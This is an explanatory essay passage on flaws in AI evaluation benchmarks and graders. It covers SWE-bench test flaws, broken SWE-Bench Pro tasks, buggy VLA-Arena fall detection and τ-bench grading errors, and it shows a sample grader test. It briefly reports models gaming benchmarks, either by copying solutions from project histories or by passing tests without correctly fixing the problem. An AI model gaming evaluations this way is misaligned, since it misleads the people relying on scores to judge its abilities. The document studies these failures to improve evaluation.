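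OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. The audit deliberately looked at difficult problems, so this share doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but it means at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems were flawed.

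The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests required particular implementation details. One problem's tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one problem's description covers a single bug in SymPy, but its tests cover three.

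When a developer writes tests to fit their own solution, that solution passes even if the tests would reject other correct ones. To find this flaw, a tester needs a second correct solution from somebody who hasn't seen the first.

Tests can also accept wrong solutions. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed 5.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without fixing them correctly. That work found errors in 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions. Coverage can show which parts of the reference solution the tests never execute. Mutation testing goes further by altering the reference solution. If an altered version is wrong but still passes the tests, the grader would accept the same wrong answer from a model.

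OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. By then the best models' score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models could not have scored much above 70% unless some of the broken tasks accept incomplete solutions, or the models guessed or found the tasks' hidden requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

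KernelBench's differential test changes the numbers in the arrays but never their shape or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflates the share of kernels marked correct by about 31 percentage points.

A fully tested harness would still reproduce all of these errors, because they lie in the tests it runs. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) describes a different kind of fault, in which the code grader defined the function containing each problem's tests but never called it, so it gave credit to code that didn't solve the problem. The researchers had to drop the models that had trained on this grader's rewards from the study. A coverage report that included the test function would have shown that its lines never ran, and testing the grader on a wrong answer would also have exposed the fault.

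### A safety score that penalised success

VLA-Arena is a leaderboard for models that control robots. It reports a safety cost for each model, and people read a lower cost as safer. Knocking over an object, for example, adds 10 points. In *Rewarding Success as Risk*, Jiang (2026) tested the fall-detection code with a robot that never moved. The released version still recorded teapots as fallen in 87% of checks, and in another group of tasks it recorded the objects as fallen in all 1,950 checks.

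To detect falls, the code compared each object's position with an incorrect stored position. In the teapot tasks, the harness saved the positions before replacing the scene with a different starting arrangement. It also read the four numbers that describe a rotation in the wrong order, so a turn of about 11 degrees could count as a fall when the limit should have been about 29. In the other tasks, the stored position was about 7 cm too high and a drop of more than 5 cm counted as a fall, so objects counted as fallen when they settled onto the surface, before the robot did anything.

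The harness penalized falls only when the robot completed its task, so more capable models received more false penalties. Jiang scored the same recorded actions with both the released code and a newer version.

| Model | Cost with released code | Cost with newer code |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 6.36 | 1.08 |
| SmolVLA | 3.92 | 15.3 |

SmolVLA looks safer than π0 with the released code but much less safe with the newer code. Removing the fall penalty from the released code makes the two models almost equal. The large gap with the newer code comes mostly from penalties for touching obstacles with the gripper. Jiang doesn't treat either order as a real safety ranking. The newer code avoids the fall problem without correcting the stored positions, by checking only whether an object tilts by more than 30 degrees. It would presumably miss an object that drops to the floor and lands upright.

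The scores of 26 of the leaderboard's 30 entries are consistent with the faulty version, although this doesn't prove that it produced them. Comparing the two versions, like any differential test, doesn't show which one is correct. The motionless robot is a clearer test because it can't have knocked anything over, and running it doesn't require a GPU.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a bug in extracting multiple-choice answers inflated a gap in a safety evaluation to 48 points. The gap shrank to 15 points after the researchers made the code accept only valid answer letters. Their main pipeline already had that check, so the bug didn't affect it. A property-based test checking that the extracted answer is always one of the options would have caught the bug.

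### Choosing known answers and reading transcripts

A few known answers for each task can test much of a grader:

```
def test_grader(run, task):
    assert run(task, task.reference_solution) == 1
    assert run(task, task.different_correct_solution) == 1
    assert run(task, "") == 0
    assert run(task, task.plausible_mistake) == 0
```

The `run` function should send each answer through the whole harness. Passing answers directly to τ-bench's grader would have missed the ungraded conversations, because the grader worked correctly whenever it ran. Anthropic recommends a reference solution for every task, and says that a task that no model passes in many attempts is usually broken.

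Reading transcripts can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used transcripts to study how often leading agents succeed on a τ-bench airline task five times in a row. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had reduced the measured success rate by nearly 50%. The same benchmark overrated an agent that did nothing, giving it 38%.

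A small sample of transcripts is often enough to include an example of a failure. With 49% of the general agent's conversations ungraded, five random transcripts would include at least one ungraded conversation 97% of the time. But the reader would have to notice that the grade was missing, just as someone checking whether graders saw chains of thought has to know that graders shouldn't see them.

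The transcripts can be wrong. τ-bench's grader finds the correct final state of the database by running the reference solution in the same environment that records the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions listed as the agent's in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed the complete correct sequence. The raw logs of the model's calls were still accurate, so a reader could check the records against them. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the fault within five weeks and added a warning, but left the stored records unchanged.

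Saved transcripts are also useful for testing changes to the grader, because their old scores are known. When Liu regraded four files from the newer τ²-bench, their scores fell by 59 to 82 percentage points. The regrading command had failed to recognise the agent's name and rebuilt the environment without some of the tools. It printed warnings about individual tool calls but still produced a score. A similar file with an agent name that the command recognised kept its original score.
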